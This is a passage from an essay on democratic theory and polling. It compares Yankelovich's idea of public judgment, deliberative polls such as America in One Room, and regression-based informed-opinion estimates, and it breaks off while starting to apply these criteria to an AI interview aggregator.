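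Yankelovich attributes this resistance mainly to people's feeling that politicians and experts exclude them from decisions that affect their lives. People who have no say in a decision have little reason to think about the sacrifices it requires, and "waste, fraud, and abuse" is a convenient explanation because it implies that nobody honest will have to give anything up. He thinks people will make sacrifices without resentment only if they understand why the sacrifices are necessary and have some say in what they are.

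Wishful thinking gives way gradually as people weigh the choices, and the two stages overlap. Weighing is difficult because two things people value often conflict. The one example Yankelovich could find in health care concerned the extreme measures doctors take to keep dying patients alive a little longer. Over five years, the share of older Americans who had doubts about always doing everything possible rose from 40 to 64 percent. They presumably valued life as much as ever, but had come to see that other things also mattered at the end of it.

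Yankelovich borrowed the term "working through" from psychology because "thinking through" leaves out feelings and moral concerns. The same distinction explains why resolution has two stages, one intellectual and one emotional. Most Americans, he says, accept free speech in principle but can forget the principle in the heat of the moment when somebody burns a flag, because they have resolved the issue intellectually but not yet emotionally.

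Experts go through a similar process and then forget that they did. Education Week's *'The Public Will Not Blindly Follow the Experts'* (1995) applied the idea of stages to school reform. Education leaders had spent fifteen years arguing among themselves about what was wrong with schools. Even if their conclusions were good, they were unlikely to persuade parents who had not had the same arguments.

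### Catastrophic care and the Clinton plan

Congress had already once mistaken concern about a problem for willingness to pay for a solution. In 1988, polls showed that 69 percent of older Americans were deeply worried about the cost of catastrophic illness and supported a programme to deal with it. That July, Congress passed a law that capped what patients would pay for catastrophic hospital care at $2,000, to be funded by higher premiums for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. According to Yankelovich, legislators had inferred from the polls that older people would accept the premiums. Older people did not accept them, and Congress repealed the law a year and a half later.

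It is consistent to want protection from a huge hospital bill but not at the price Congress set, so the 69 percent were not necessarily confused, and some of them may have thought it through. The mistake was to treat their answer to one question as an answer to another. Congress would probably have had warning if a poll had stated the premium, which is the practical reason to treat acceptance of consequences as a separate mark of public judgment.

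In 1992, Yankelovich warned that politicians were about to repeat the mistake on a larger scale. One poll had found 77 percent support for national health insurance, and he wrote that any leader who believed the figure was deluding himself. He predicted that a national debate would increase resistance as people learned that the options involved higher costs and less choice.

Bill Clinton won the election and proposed a plan to cover everyone. In the 2004 talk, Yankelovich said he had analysed some seventeen polls on the plan and found average support of 71 percent. When his researchers pressed people on how firmly they held that view, and they began to realize the plan had costs and inconveniences, support fell to 34 percent. The plan failed in Congress in 1994.

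This result supports the 1992 article, because Yankelovich published the prediction before there was a Clinton plan. But 34 percent wasn't necessarily the public's judgment. The respondents were pressed about drawbacks, and KFF's polls on Medicare-for-all found that support can also jump when people hear about benefits. Opponents might have changed their minds just as easily. A fair test would also have asked them whether they accepted the consequences of leaving millions of people uninsured. The drop from 71 to 34 percent is strong evidence that support for the plan was mass opinion, but we can infer little from it about what the public would have concluded after working through the issue.

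### The mushiness index

Yankelovich had tried to develop a warning to accompany poll results about a decade before the Fortune article. MediaPost describes a two-year research project in the early 1980s, paid for by Time magazine, that produced the "mushiness index", a set of four questions to ask alongside an ordinary poll question. The answers let the polling firm say whether opinion on an issue was firm or mushy, meaning likely to change.

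According to Walker Smith, who later ran the firm, in *The Formula For Scrutinizing Brand Survey Data* (2024), the four questions cover whether the issue affects the respondent personally, how much she thinks she knows about it, whether she has thought it through and talked it over with others, and how likely she is to change her mind. Opinions were mushier on foreign policy than on domestic policy, probably because foreign policy affects people less directly. They were also mushier when the question was about opposing something than when it was about favouring something.

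Knowing how firmly people hold their answers can change the meaning of a poll result. Moore describes an experiment in which pollsters asked New Yorkers in two ways about building more bike lanes. When asked the usual question, a substantial majority were in favour and only 4 percent gave no opinion, although 40 percent of the same respondents said they had paid little or no attention to the subject. When the pollsters used a version that separated out people with no meaningful opinion, a little over a fifth were in favour, about as many were against, and just over half had no real view.

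Yankelovich's firm made its results freely available and hoped that other pollsters would adopt the index, but they never did. The index also measures less than he wanted, because it estimates stability but doesn't directly measure whether a person's views contradict each other or whether she would accept their consequences. For the question about knowledge, people rate how informed they feel, and feeling informed makes opinions firm whether or not the information is true. Elena, who read only the repeal campaign's material about the Washington tax, might well get a firmer score than Ruth, who spent a month worrying about both sides. The question about changing one's mind has a similar flaw, because open-minded people get a mushier score.

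### A settled prejudice

A man might want his town to keep out families of a particular ethnic group. His opinion would appear to have all three marks of public judgment if he had held it for forty years, applied it even to a colleague he likes, and knew that the local school might close for lack of children and that his house would lose value, but preferred that to having the neighbours.

Whole societies have held such opinions. *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) lists several from the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, including support for racial science, segregation, and laws against Chinese and Japanese immigration. Most of the public went along with these ideas for decades, and deferring to the experts of the time would not have helped, because political leaders and respected scholars promoted the same ideas.

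One possible reply relies on the last of the seven stages, which requires a morally responsible judgment. Yankelovich believes that people start out putting themselves first, but that with time and some support from those around them, "people struggle to do the right thing, often successfully". If so, the man in the town has not finished the stages. But the criterion then depends on somebody else's opinion of what is right. Yankelovich also says that issues can get stuck for decades, and that judgment on slavery and women's rights may have taken centuries. We can now say that opinion on slavery was stuck in 1800, but a pollster at the time who found a stable, coherent majority prepared to live with the consequences could not have known that.

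A more promising reply is that the man has faced the consequences that fall on him but may never have considered what it is like to be the family that can't buy a house. In the 2004 talk, Yankelovich compares public judgment to what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called representative thinking, in which people look at an issue from many points of view besides their own. A test that required people to consider the excluded family's point of view would catch many prejudices, but not all, because some people understand the harm and don't mind it.

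So a society needs another standard for deciding which opinions are acceptable. Hochschild judges public opinion by whether it moves the country towards a liberal democracy, in which institutions protect every citizen's autonomy, dignity and chance of a good life. This standard applies to the content of an opinion, and it can conflict with what people have concluded after years of working through an issue. Yankelovich said he had come to regard public judgment as a form of wisdom. The man in the town is a reason to claim less for it, because his opinion is wrong even though it is a reliable guide to what he will support or tolerate.

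### A sudden emergency

Emergencies create the opposite problem, since a decision may be necessary long before anyone has worked through the issue. According to the 1992 article, public judgment on a complex issue takes at least ten years. Yankelovich's criterion has no equivalent of Dahl's time limit, so opinion in the first days of a crisis counts as mass opinion even if nobody could have done better.

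Yankelovich's own example is a reason to take that seriously. In 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and millions of Americans were sure that Soviet leaders had knowingly murdered the passengers. Polls found that many thought President Reagan's response was too weak, although Europeans thought it was fierce. Yankelovich believed that many Americans would have endorsed almost any retaliation in that mood, but they later had second thoughts.

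In 2004, Yankelovich revised his timetable, saying that people can sometimes reach a judgment within weeks. Emergencies are also rarely new in every respect. The 1992 article claims that Americans had already gone through all seven stages on whether their country should withdraw from the world. A public that has settled that question can draw on its judgment in a foreign crisis, even if it has never heard of the country involved. But where people have no such judgment to draw on, a government may have to act without one. It can at least prefer reversible measures and ask people again once they have had time to think.

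### Who decides that an opinion is mature

People can mistake an opinion they agree with for a mature one. A textbook distributed by Lumen Learning uses Yankelovich's book to explain American views on immigration. Polls in 2011 found that the public wanted tougher laws, but the textbook says that people support more generous policies when they exercise public judgment and consider consequences such as the welfare of immigrants' children. If people had been asked to consider the strain on a border town's hospital instead, their views might have moved the other way, and the textbook doesn't explain why that wouldn't also be public judgment.

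Yankelovich did something similar. In the Fortune article, he wrote that many years and many crises would probably have to pass before Americans accepted "the need to ration, regulate, reform, and even revolutionize health care". He had decided what the public's judgment would be before the public reached it. In his 1984 essay, he said that the public had worked through its attitude to science, going from naive acceptance in the 1950s to naive rejection and then to a balanced judgment. Between 80 and 90 percent had favourable views of science in the 1950s, a bare majority did in the mid-1970s, and over 80 percent did in the early 1980s, though the last figure came from a different question. The first and last percentages are too similar to show that the public's early view was naive and its later view balanced. Yankelovich based that distinction on his reading of the times, which may have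 been right, but another observer could have called the same figures a return to naivety.

The definition is more even-handed than these uses of it. Someone who insists that everybody should get unlimited care, and who would pay whatever taxes that took, has all three marks but disagrees with Yankelovich about rationing. Yankelovich also insisted that an informed public would not simply adopt the experts' views. A pollster can guard against bias by choosing which consequences to ask about before seeing the results, and by asking both sides about equally serious ones. It also helps if each side writes the questions for the other.

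### Whether the stages could be wrong

The seven stages are harder to defend than the three marks, because it is difficult to imagine evidence that would refute them. Opinion can take weeks or centuries to mature, and it can get stuck. If people changed their minds about an issue that had supposedly reached the last stage, a defender could say it had never got that far. More than thirty years after the Fortune article, American support for government health insurance still shifts drastically when people hear about costs. That fits the theory, since the issue may be stuck in the stage of wishful thinking, but the theory would also have fitted if opinion had settled quickly.

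Even Yankelovich had trouble assigning an issue to one of his stages. Early in the article, he says most of the public is mired in wishful thinking about health care, and in his discussion of that stage he says no issue illustrates it better. A few paragraphs later, he says health care hasn't yet reached the wishful thinking stage among the broad public. He probably meant that people held unrealistic beliefs but had not yet had to defend them against a real proposal. Still, if he can put one issue both inside and outside a stage, two researchers working independently would probably disagree about many others.

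Yankelovich could reply that the stages are a rough guide for politicians, who mainly need to know whether the public has faced the drawbacks of a policy. A researcher could test this by declaring in advance that opinion is mature on one issue and immature on another, presenting people with equally serious drawbacks on both, and seeing whether support holds up better where opinion is supposed to be mature. The prediction about health care in 1992 was half of such a test, because it lacked a comparison with an issue that Yankelovich considered settled, such as America's role in the world.

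### Is public opinion already sensible?

In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) challenge the idea that mass opinion needs much repair. They collected American surveys going back to 1935 and found 1,128 policy questions asked at least twice in the same words. On 58 percent of these questions, the national result never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. Nearly half of the 556 significant changes they found were smaller than 10 points. Among 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to detect swings back and forth, only 18 percent showed any.

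When opinion did change, they could almost always find a sensible reason. For example, fewer people wanted to spend money on the space programme during a recession. They say that even abrupt shifts on foreign policy were nearly always reasonable responses to events and tended not to reverse quickly, which contradicts the impression Yankelovich took from the Korean airliner.

They accept that individuals' answers are often unstable, but a national total pools people's judgments as well as cancelling out random errors. Suppose each person has a 55 percent chance of being right about whether a policy would work, and everyone judges independently. A majority of 101 such people will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, means that a large group can be very accurate even when each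 member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The theorem works in reverse if people are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of 101 people has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time. The theorem also fails if everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason, and Page and Shapiro think this happens. They found that experts and commentators on television news could move opinion a long way, and they warn that officials often mislead the public, especially about foreign affairs. As one example, they compare how American news media treated the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner with how they treated the later American attack on an Iranian one. The public can respond sensibly to what it hears and still be wrong if what it hears is false.

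Page and Shapiro's evidence does refute Yankelovich's claim that immature opinions flip-flop "at the slightest provocation", since national percentages clearly don't. But their figures come from repeating the same question, and the Clinton plan lost its majority when people faced a different question, about costs. Support for national health insurance could stay at 77 percent for twenty years if no pollster mentioned the taxes needed to fund it. That support would be stable in Page and Shapiro's sense, but a government that relied on it would still face opposition when people had to pay those taxes.

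Page and Shapiro could answer that people don't need to work through every issue themselves. A voter who takes her cue from a group she trusts can form an opinion that fits her values, and may avoid spending several years working through the issue. This seems right for many ordinary decisions. It is less convincing for decisions that require sacrifice, because the voter has to make the sacrifice herself, for example by paying an insurance premium. Collective opinion is probably a good guide to what the public wants from government in general, but a poor guide to whether people will accept the sacrifices a specific plan requires.

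### Whether the reflection must have happened

Yankelovich argues that people have to do the reflecting themselves. The media can raise their awareness and experts can draw up their options, but he describes weighing the choices as "work that the public must do for itself; there are no shortcuts". He also warns that telling a pollster you would accept a small tax increase is wholly different from accepting one. On this view, acceptance is something a person does, so a forecast that she would accept a policy is not the same as her accepting it.

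His later work nevertheless seems to offer a shortcut. Participedia's *Choicework Dialogue™ (Viewpoint Learning)* (2012) describes a method he developed in which about forty people, chosen to resemble the wider public, spend eight hours on an issue. They get a workbook that sets out up to four approaches, with the values behind each and its drawbacks. They fill in a survey, agree on the future they want, discuss what they would give up to get it, and then fill in the survey again. The organizers call the later parts of the day "working through" and "resolution", so the participants are supposed to do in one day most of what the Fortune article says takes at least ten years.

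Opinions shift during these dialogues. In New Mexico, support for spending more on young children, even if it meant cutting health and public safety, fell from 77 to 56 percent. Participedia treats such changes as a sign of genuine deliberation, but a slanted workbook could also produce them. Von Lieres and Kahane object that political and social elites decide what goes into the workbook, which leaves citizens to choose among options others have framed.

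The method is compatible with "no shortcuts" for the forty participants. They do the weighing themselves, though faster and with help, and Yankelovich said in 2004 that they go through at least some of the stages. The state's other residents have not done this weighing. The result estimates what they would conclude if they did, and Yankelovich presented the method as a research tool for finding that out. He did not say that the rest of the public had reached a judgment.

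Moore calls estimates like this hypothetical opinion and gives the example of Frank Lautenberg, a senator from New Jersey who ran for re-election at 84. When pollsters told voters his age, a majority said he was too old, and when they didn't, a majority said he was not. The first result was worth knowing, since his opponents could have publicized his age, but reporting it as voters' current opinion was misleading.

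A prediction about Dale, the delivery driver who never thought about the Washington tax, is hypothetical in the same way. It might correctly describe a view that he would hold firmly, reconcile with his other views and stick to once he faced the consequences. But he doesn't hold that view yet, so it can't be public judgment, however accurate the model is. A month of fishing would settle Dale's complaint under Dahl's criterion but not under Yankelovich's. If keeping the tax drove businesses out of the state, Ruth would have expected it, but Dale would be in much the same position as the older Americans who learned in 1988 what their new insurance would cost.

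## Estimating what an informed public would think: deliberative polls and statistical models

Two established methods estimate what the whole public would think if it were better informed. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public studies and discusses an issue, and researchers treat the participants' final opinions as an estimate of what everyone would think after doing the same. For an informed-opinion estimate, a statistician uses a survey that also tested political knowledge, compares well-informed people with badly informed people who are otherwise similar, and calculates what the result would have been if everyone had been well informed. Washington could have used either method to guess what voters like Dale would think of its income tax, without asking them all to study it for a month.

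### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll as an answer to what economists call rational ignorance. A single vote among millions almost never changes a result, so a voter has little to gain from studying tax policy. In a discussion group of thirteen, she has more influence, and the others will want to know her reasons. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites psychological research suggesting that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments.

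A full deliberative poll goes like this:

1. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks a briefing that gives the case for and against each proposal.
2. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire before seeing the briefing.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups that the organizers have put together at random. A moderator runs each discussion without revealing an opinion.
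4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
5. Everyone answers the first questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group fills in both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions, so that researchers can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of that month's news. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies usually work towards a joint recommendation, but participants in a deliberative poll never have to vote or agree. This should reduce the pressure to go along with the group.

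Fishkin claims that the second set of answers shows what the public would think under good conditions, meaning enough time, balanced information and discussion with people who disagree. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), which describes Stanford's online version, calls the result a hypothetical "informed public opinion". The participants actually learn about the issue and weigh it, while everyone else's reflection is hypothetical. The same would be true of Dahl's minipopulus, although he had in mind a year rather than a weekend.

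### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from around the country, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over about the same period. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 specific proposals on these topics from 0 to 10. They alternated between small groups and expert panels in 90-minute sessions, and kept the same group of about thirteen people all weekend.

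Opinion in the control group hardly changed. Some of the changes among participants were enormous:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
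| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol people automatically in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |

Democrats moved away from several expensive proposals after worrying about the national debt, which is roughly what Yankelovich meant by giving up wishful thinking. Most of them still supported the Medicare proposal after hearing hours of arguments on both sides. The Republican percentages come from only about 130 people, so sampling error could put each one off by eight or nine points, far too little to explain a 39-point change.

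On 26 of the proposals, majorities of the two parties started on opposite sides, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Compared with the control group, the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26, including the trade agreement, which both ended up supporting.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. But someone at the end of a scale can only move one way, so if some of them had picked their first answer more or less at random, as Converse's work suggests, their average would have moved inwards even without deliberation. The control group provides a check, because its members faced the same scale. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants moved significantly further inwards than the control group on all 26 proposals.

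Agreement between the parties doesn't show that their opinions improved. Participants became much more sympathetic to immigrants, for example, and many of them knew someone who was undocumented and talked about it in their groups. They may have learned something important about how the rules affect people, or the stories may have influenced them more than they should have. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that argument matters by linking opinion change after deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned points, but the results varied with the definition of a good argument.

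### Who comes and what they discuss

The participants in Dallas were not quite a cross-section of American voters. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same event, compares them with the control group. The share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants. The researchers also used the 26 polarized proposals to place everyone on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and participants started out 0.33 points further left than the control group. Their average moved left by 0.27 points during the weekend, which is less than this initial gap. The change was small partly because a move to the right on the economy offset some of the movement to the left on everything else.

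Subtracting the control group's changes from the participants' accounts for the groups' different starting points, but people willing to spend a weekend debating with strangers may still be unusually easy to persuade. At the outset, the two groups gave similar answers to five of seven questions about general political knowledge and were about equally likely to think that people who disagreed with them had good reasons. These similarities are reassuring, but someone who thinks her opponents have good reasons can still be very hard to persuade.

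The organizers also choose the proposals and the arguments in the briefing. As O'Flynn and Sood point out, an organizer could influence opinion on immigrants' rights by pairing the subject with terrorism, or with the global movement of capital. Participants won't reliably notice this kind of bias. In Dallas, more than 90 percent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but people are much better at noticing a pushy moderator than an argument missing from the briefing. Publishing the briefing before the event, and inviting the losing side of earlier debates to criticize it, would help more than asking participants afterwards whether it seemed fair.

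### The polls of 2025 and 2026

If a deliberative poll measures what the public would think, similar polls should give similar results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports on a weekend in June 2025 when 175 Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia and considered several of the proposals from Dallas, while 502 others served as a control group. Support for savings bonds for newborns fell again among Democrats, but only from 57 to 50 percent, compared with 62 to 21 in Dallas. Republican support for protecting immigrants brought to the country as children rose by 20 points, close to the 25 in Dallas, though it started at half the Dallas level. Overall support for admitting fewer refugees stayed at about 43 percent.

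The comparison is rough because six years had passed, Pennsylvania is one state, and some of the wording had changed. The sample was also so small that a rise from 29 to 40 percent in support for wider access to school vouchers was not statistically significant. Still, the direction of change was more consistent than its size, except on refugees, where both varied. The 21 percent from Dallas is better read as what one group of Democrats concluded in 2019 than as the informed opinion of Democrats in general.

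In Philadelphia, 59 percent of participants supported requiring able-bodied Medicaid recipients to work 20 hours a week or train for a job. Support was about the same after a weekend spent considering arguments from both sides, including the danger that paperwork would disqualify people by mistake. When KFF presented a similar point on its own to supporters of a work requirement, about half of them switched sides. KFF's figures for opinion after a single argument are therefore probably poor estimates of what people would conclude after hearing all the arguments.

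Over a weekend of deliberation in Philadelphia, support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 percent, while support for raising defence spending by 5 percent a year fell from 44 to 29 percent. These views are consistent if people think the United States already has enough weapons to deter China, and the participants did discuss whether it has. The weekend gave them a chance to face the consequences of their views, but the standard questionnaire does not test whether they accepted those consequences. Yankelovich would have wanted it to ask whether they would still defend Taiwan if that required the extra money.

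Some changes probably had little to do with information. The share of participants who were dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 75 to 54 percent, which the organizers attributed to the experience of facing hard choices together. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans had also become warmer towards each other by 13 or 14 degrees on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". The good conditions in Fishkin's claim therefore include getting to know a dozen strangers, so a public that had only read the briefing might have reached different conclusions.

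Two other polls in late 2025 were about artificial intelligence. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one in October, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. In November, 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should develop AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks but were open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, and more planned to join a second forum in 2026. Because the November forum was about how to build and use agents, participants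 who didn't want companies to build them at all probably had less chance to influence the result than those who wanted approval requirements.

The November poll took place on Stanford's online platform, where groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video. Meeting online saves the cost of flights and hotels, so organizers could afford much larger samples than the 175 people in Philadelphia.

### Reading alone or talking together

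Bringing people together is the expensive part of a deliberative poll, and researchers disagree about how much it contributes to changes in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues defend it by citing earlier experiments that tested parts of the process separately. People who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that is generally true, sending everyone in Washington a balanced booklet on the income tax would have left most opinions largely unchanged.

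An Australian citizens' jury suggests the opposite. It considered the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through rainforest in the country's far northeast, and, according to Participedia, lasted four days. The jurors went through an information phase and then a formal discussion phase. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase. They argue that the jurors were doing a lot of "deliberation within", or weighing the matter in their own heads, and that theorists of democracy may have paid too much attention to talk.

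The jury can't settle the question, because the information always came before the discussion. If most people who will change their minds do so at the first good opportunity, whichever phase comes first will seem to matter more. The jurors also knew they would soon have to discuss the road with each other, which gave them a good reason to think hard while listening to a witness. Someone who gets a booklet in the post has no such reason. Both findings could therefore be correct, if private thinking causes much of the change in opinion but people do it because they expect a discussion. To test this, researchers could tell two groups to expect a discussion, cancel it for one of them, and give a third group only the booklet.

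A 2016 blog post, *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation*, argues that jurors should hear balanced evidence but be discouraged from talking to each other, so that their errors are more independent, as the Condorcet jury theorem requires. This would stop one persuasive speaker from misleading everybody, but it would make the quality of the briefing even more important, since jurors would be less able to tell each other what it left out. Niemeyer's later work with colleagues, *How Deliberation Happens*, still supports discussion. It endorses the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups.

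### Ten months later

In July 2020, the researchers asked the Dallas participants about the polarized proposals again. On the ten-point scale, their average position on immigration had fallen from 4.34 to 3.17 during the weekend, then risen back to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it had risen from 4.26 to 4.79, then fallen back to 4.34. Once Fishkin and colleagues took the control group into account, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to have disappeared.

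These opinions fail Yankelovich's test of stability. Fishkin and colleagues answer that a public consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. This seems partly fair, because a jury's verdict doesn't become worthless when the jurors forget the testimony. But the participants may have reversed their views because they forgot good reasons for them, or because they had adopted them in the unusually friendly atmosphere of the weekend and had second thoughts at home. A follow-up survey that also asked people which arguments they remembered, and whether they still found them convincing, could help distinguish these explanations.

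Even if the first explanation is right, a government that acts on the result will face a public that did not attend the Dallas event and participants who have mostly returned to their old opinions. The older Americans who rejected the 1988 catastrophic care law would have been no happier with it if they had learned that a sample of them had once approved of the premiums.

The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 in the control group. Participants had started further left, but a statistical model that accounted for their initial views and backgrounds still underestimated their support for Biden, especially among those with moderate policy positions and no college degree. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, in which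 participants followed the campaign more closely and kept learning about politics after they got home. Such an effect is a drawback when the aim is to measure opinion, because the more the process changes participants, the less we can infer from them about everyone else.

### The informed-opinion estimate

Statistical estimates use existing surveys, so they avoid the problem of getting people to come to Dallas. *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, 1996), *Uninformed Votes* (Larry Bartels, 1996), and *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Scott Althaus, 2003) all used versions of the same method.

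The researcher needs a survey that records each person's opinion, personal traits such as age, sex, income and education, and some measure of political knowledge. She then fits a regression, an equation that predicts support for a policy from the other answers:

support = a + b × traits + c × knowledge + d × (traits × knowledge)

The last term, called an interaction, allows knowledge to affect different people differently. Learning how a tax works might make a rich person less keen on it and a poor person more so, but without the interaction the equation would give both the same change. After estimating a, b, c and d, the researcher sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leaves their traits as they are, and calculates each person's predicted support. The average across the population is the informed-opinion estimate.

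In a hypothetical example, a country is considering a cap on rents, and a short quiz divides people into informed and uninformed groups.

| | Share of the public | Share who are informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In group A, support is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 percent. In group B, it is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 30 = 34 percent. An ordinary poll would therefore find that 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 34 = 52 percent of the public want the cap.

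Let A be 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, and let K be 1 for informed people and 0 for everyone else. The regression is then

support = 40 + 30A − 10K − 10AK

Setting K to 1 for everyone gives 50 percent support for the cap in group A and 30 percent in group B. Weighted by group size, overall support is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 percent, so the cap no longer has a majority.

A simpler method, counting only the informed answers, gives 39 percent. But it gives Group B's views too much weight, because the group is 40 percent of the public and 57 percent of the informed. The regression corrects for this, which is its main advantage over just listening to people who know a lot.

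### What the published estimates found

Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter seemed. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but not all did. Democratic candidates did almost two points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and presidents seeking to keep their party in office did almost five points better, which is more than enough to decide a close election.

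Althaus studied opinions on policies instead of candidates. His estimates typically differed from the survey results by several percentage points, and on a minority of questions the majority changed sides. The simulated informed public was more supportive of abortion rights and, on the whole, less supportive of government intervention in the economy. The Dallas participants also moved to the right on the economy and to the left on most other issues. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results are encouraging. However, the questions were different, and both methods rely heavily on people who are more interested in politics than average.

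### What else informed people have in common

The method's weakest point is its assumption that informed and uninformed people with the same recorded traits would agree if they knew the same things. Suppose all the informed people in the rent example own their homes and all the uninformed people are tenants. Tenants want the cap because they pay rent, and learning about housing policy wouldn't change their minds. True informed support is then 52 percent, but the survey data are the same as before, so the method still gives 42.

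Adding home ownership to the researcher's list of traits wouldn't help, because her survey has no informed tenants to show her what informed tenants think. Real surveys usually contain at least a few, but they seldom measure everything that affects whether people follow politics, such as curiosity, trust in government or having parents who argued about the news. Any of these might also affect opinions directly.

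Experiments can avoid this problem by giving information to randomly chosen people. In those that Fishkin and colleagues cite, information alone changed little, which suggests that part of the gap between informed and uninformed people has some other cause. Martin Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that particular facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling, did change opinions. He also found that measures of general political knowledge missed much of this effect, and that new facts had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics. The method may therefore attribute to knowledge differences that come from other traits, and may count people as fully informed when they may not know the facts that matter most to the policy.

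A high quiz score is also a poor sign of reflection. Elena could pass a test on the Washington tax even though everything she had read came from one side. Fishkin and colleagues discuss some research that found that partisans readily accept evidence they like and argue against the rest, and people who know more have more material to argue with. If Dale's knowledge is set to the maximum, he is assigned the average opinion of informed people who resemble him, including any who have never seriously considered that they might be wrong. Those people actually learned what they know, but the survey doesn't record whether they weighed it.

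Researchers could test the method against a deliberative poll. They would fit the regression to the answers people gave before the weekend, estimate informed opinion on each proposal, and compare the estimates with the answers people gave afterwards. The Dallas data are public, and *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) has already used them to test persona agents. A close match wouldn't prove either method right, since both could be biased in the same direction, but a bad mismatch would show that at least one wasn't measuring what the public would think under Fishkin's good conditions.

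### Letting the estimate decide

Bartels and Althaus used their estimates to study democracy, but the philosopher Jason Brennan wants to use such estimates to make decisions. In *Debating Democracy* (2021), written with Hélène Landemore, he defends what he calls enlightened preference voting. Everyone may vote, but each voter also reports personal traits such as age, income and race, and takes a short quiz on basic political facts. The government then calculates how the same population would have voted if everyone had got a perfect score, and that result decides the election.

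Brennan's main reason is that elections impose decisions on people who can't refuse them, and he thinks those people have a right not to be governed incompetently. Badly informed voters can also harm other people, not just themselves. He has also suggested that a few hundred citizens chosen by lot could write the quiz, to keep those in power from choosing questions that suit them.

Brennan designed his proposal to meet the usual objection to giving knowledgeable people more power, which is that they tend to be richer, whiter and more often male than the public as a whole. In the rent example, group A keeps its 60 percent of the weight even though fewer than a third of its members passed the quiz.

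But the votes of the people who failed have no effect on the result. The estimate of 42 percent uses the 50 and the 30 from the last column of the table, and it would be the same if every uninformed person had voted the other way. These voters affect the outcome only through the forms they filled in, which the government uses to decide how much weight to give to informed people in their group.

With more than two levels of knowledge, extra votes for a proposal can even lower its estimated informed support. Suppose a group has three equally large levels, and support is 60 percent among the least informed, 50 percent in the middle and 40 percent among the best informed. A straight line through those points puts fully informed support at 40 percent. If support among the least informed rises to 66 percent and nothing else changes, the best-fitting line becomes steeper and the estimate falls to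 39 percent. A more flexible equation would prevent this, but the low scorers' votes would again have no effect on the estimate.

Errors in the method also matter more in an election than in a journal article. If the cap on rents wins 52 percent of the vote and the government rejects it because estimated informed support is 42 percent, anyone with the data could check the arithmetic, but not whether the tenants would really have changed their minds. Brennan can reply that the tenants still have a voice because informed people like them speak on their behalf, but in this example all of those informed people own their homes.

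## Turning the criteria into tests an AI aggregator could run

Deliberative polls and statistical models produce estimates for a whole public. An AI aggregator that interviews people could instead try to tell whether each person's answer is a considered judgment. Suppose a city council considering free buses uses such a system to interview 1,000 residents. At first, 680 say yes and 320 say no. To find out how much thought went into those answers, the system's designers have to turn Dahl's and Yankelovich's criteria into things a machine can measure.

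| Component | What the system would measure | Data it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
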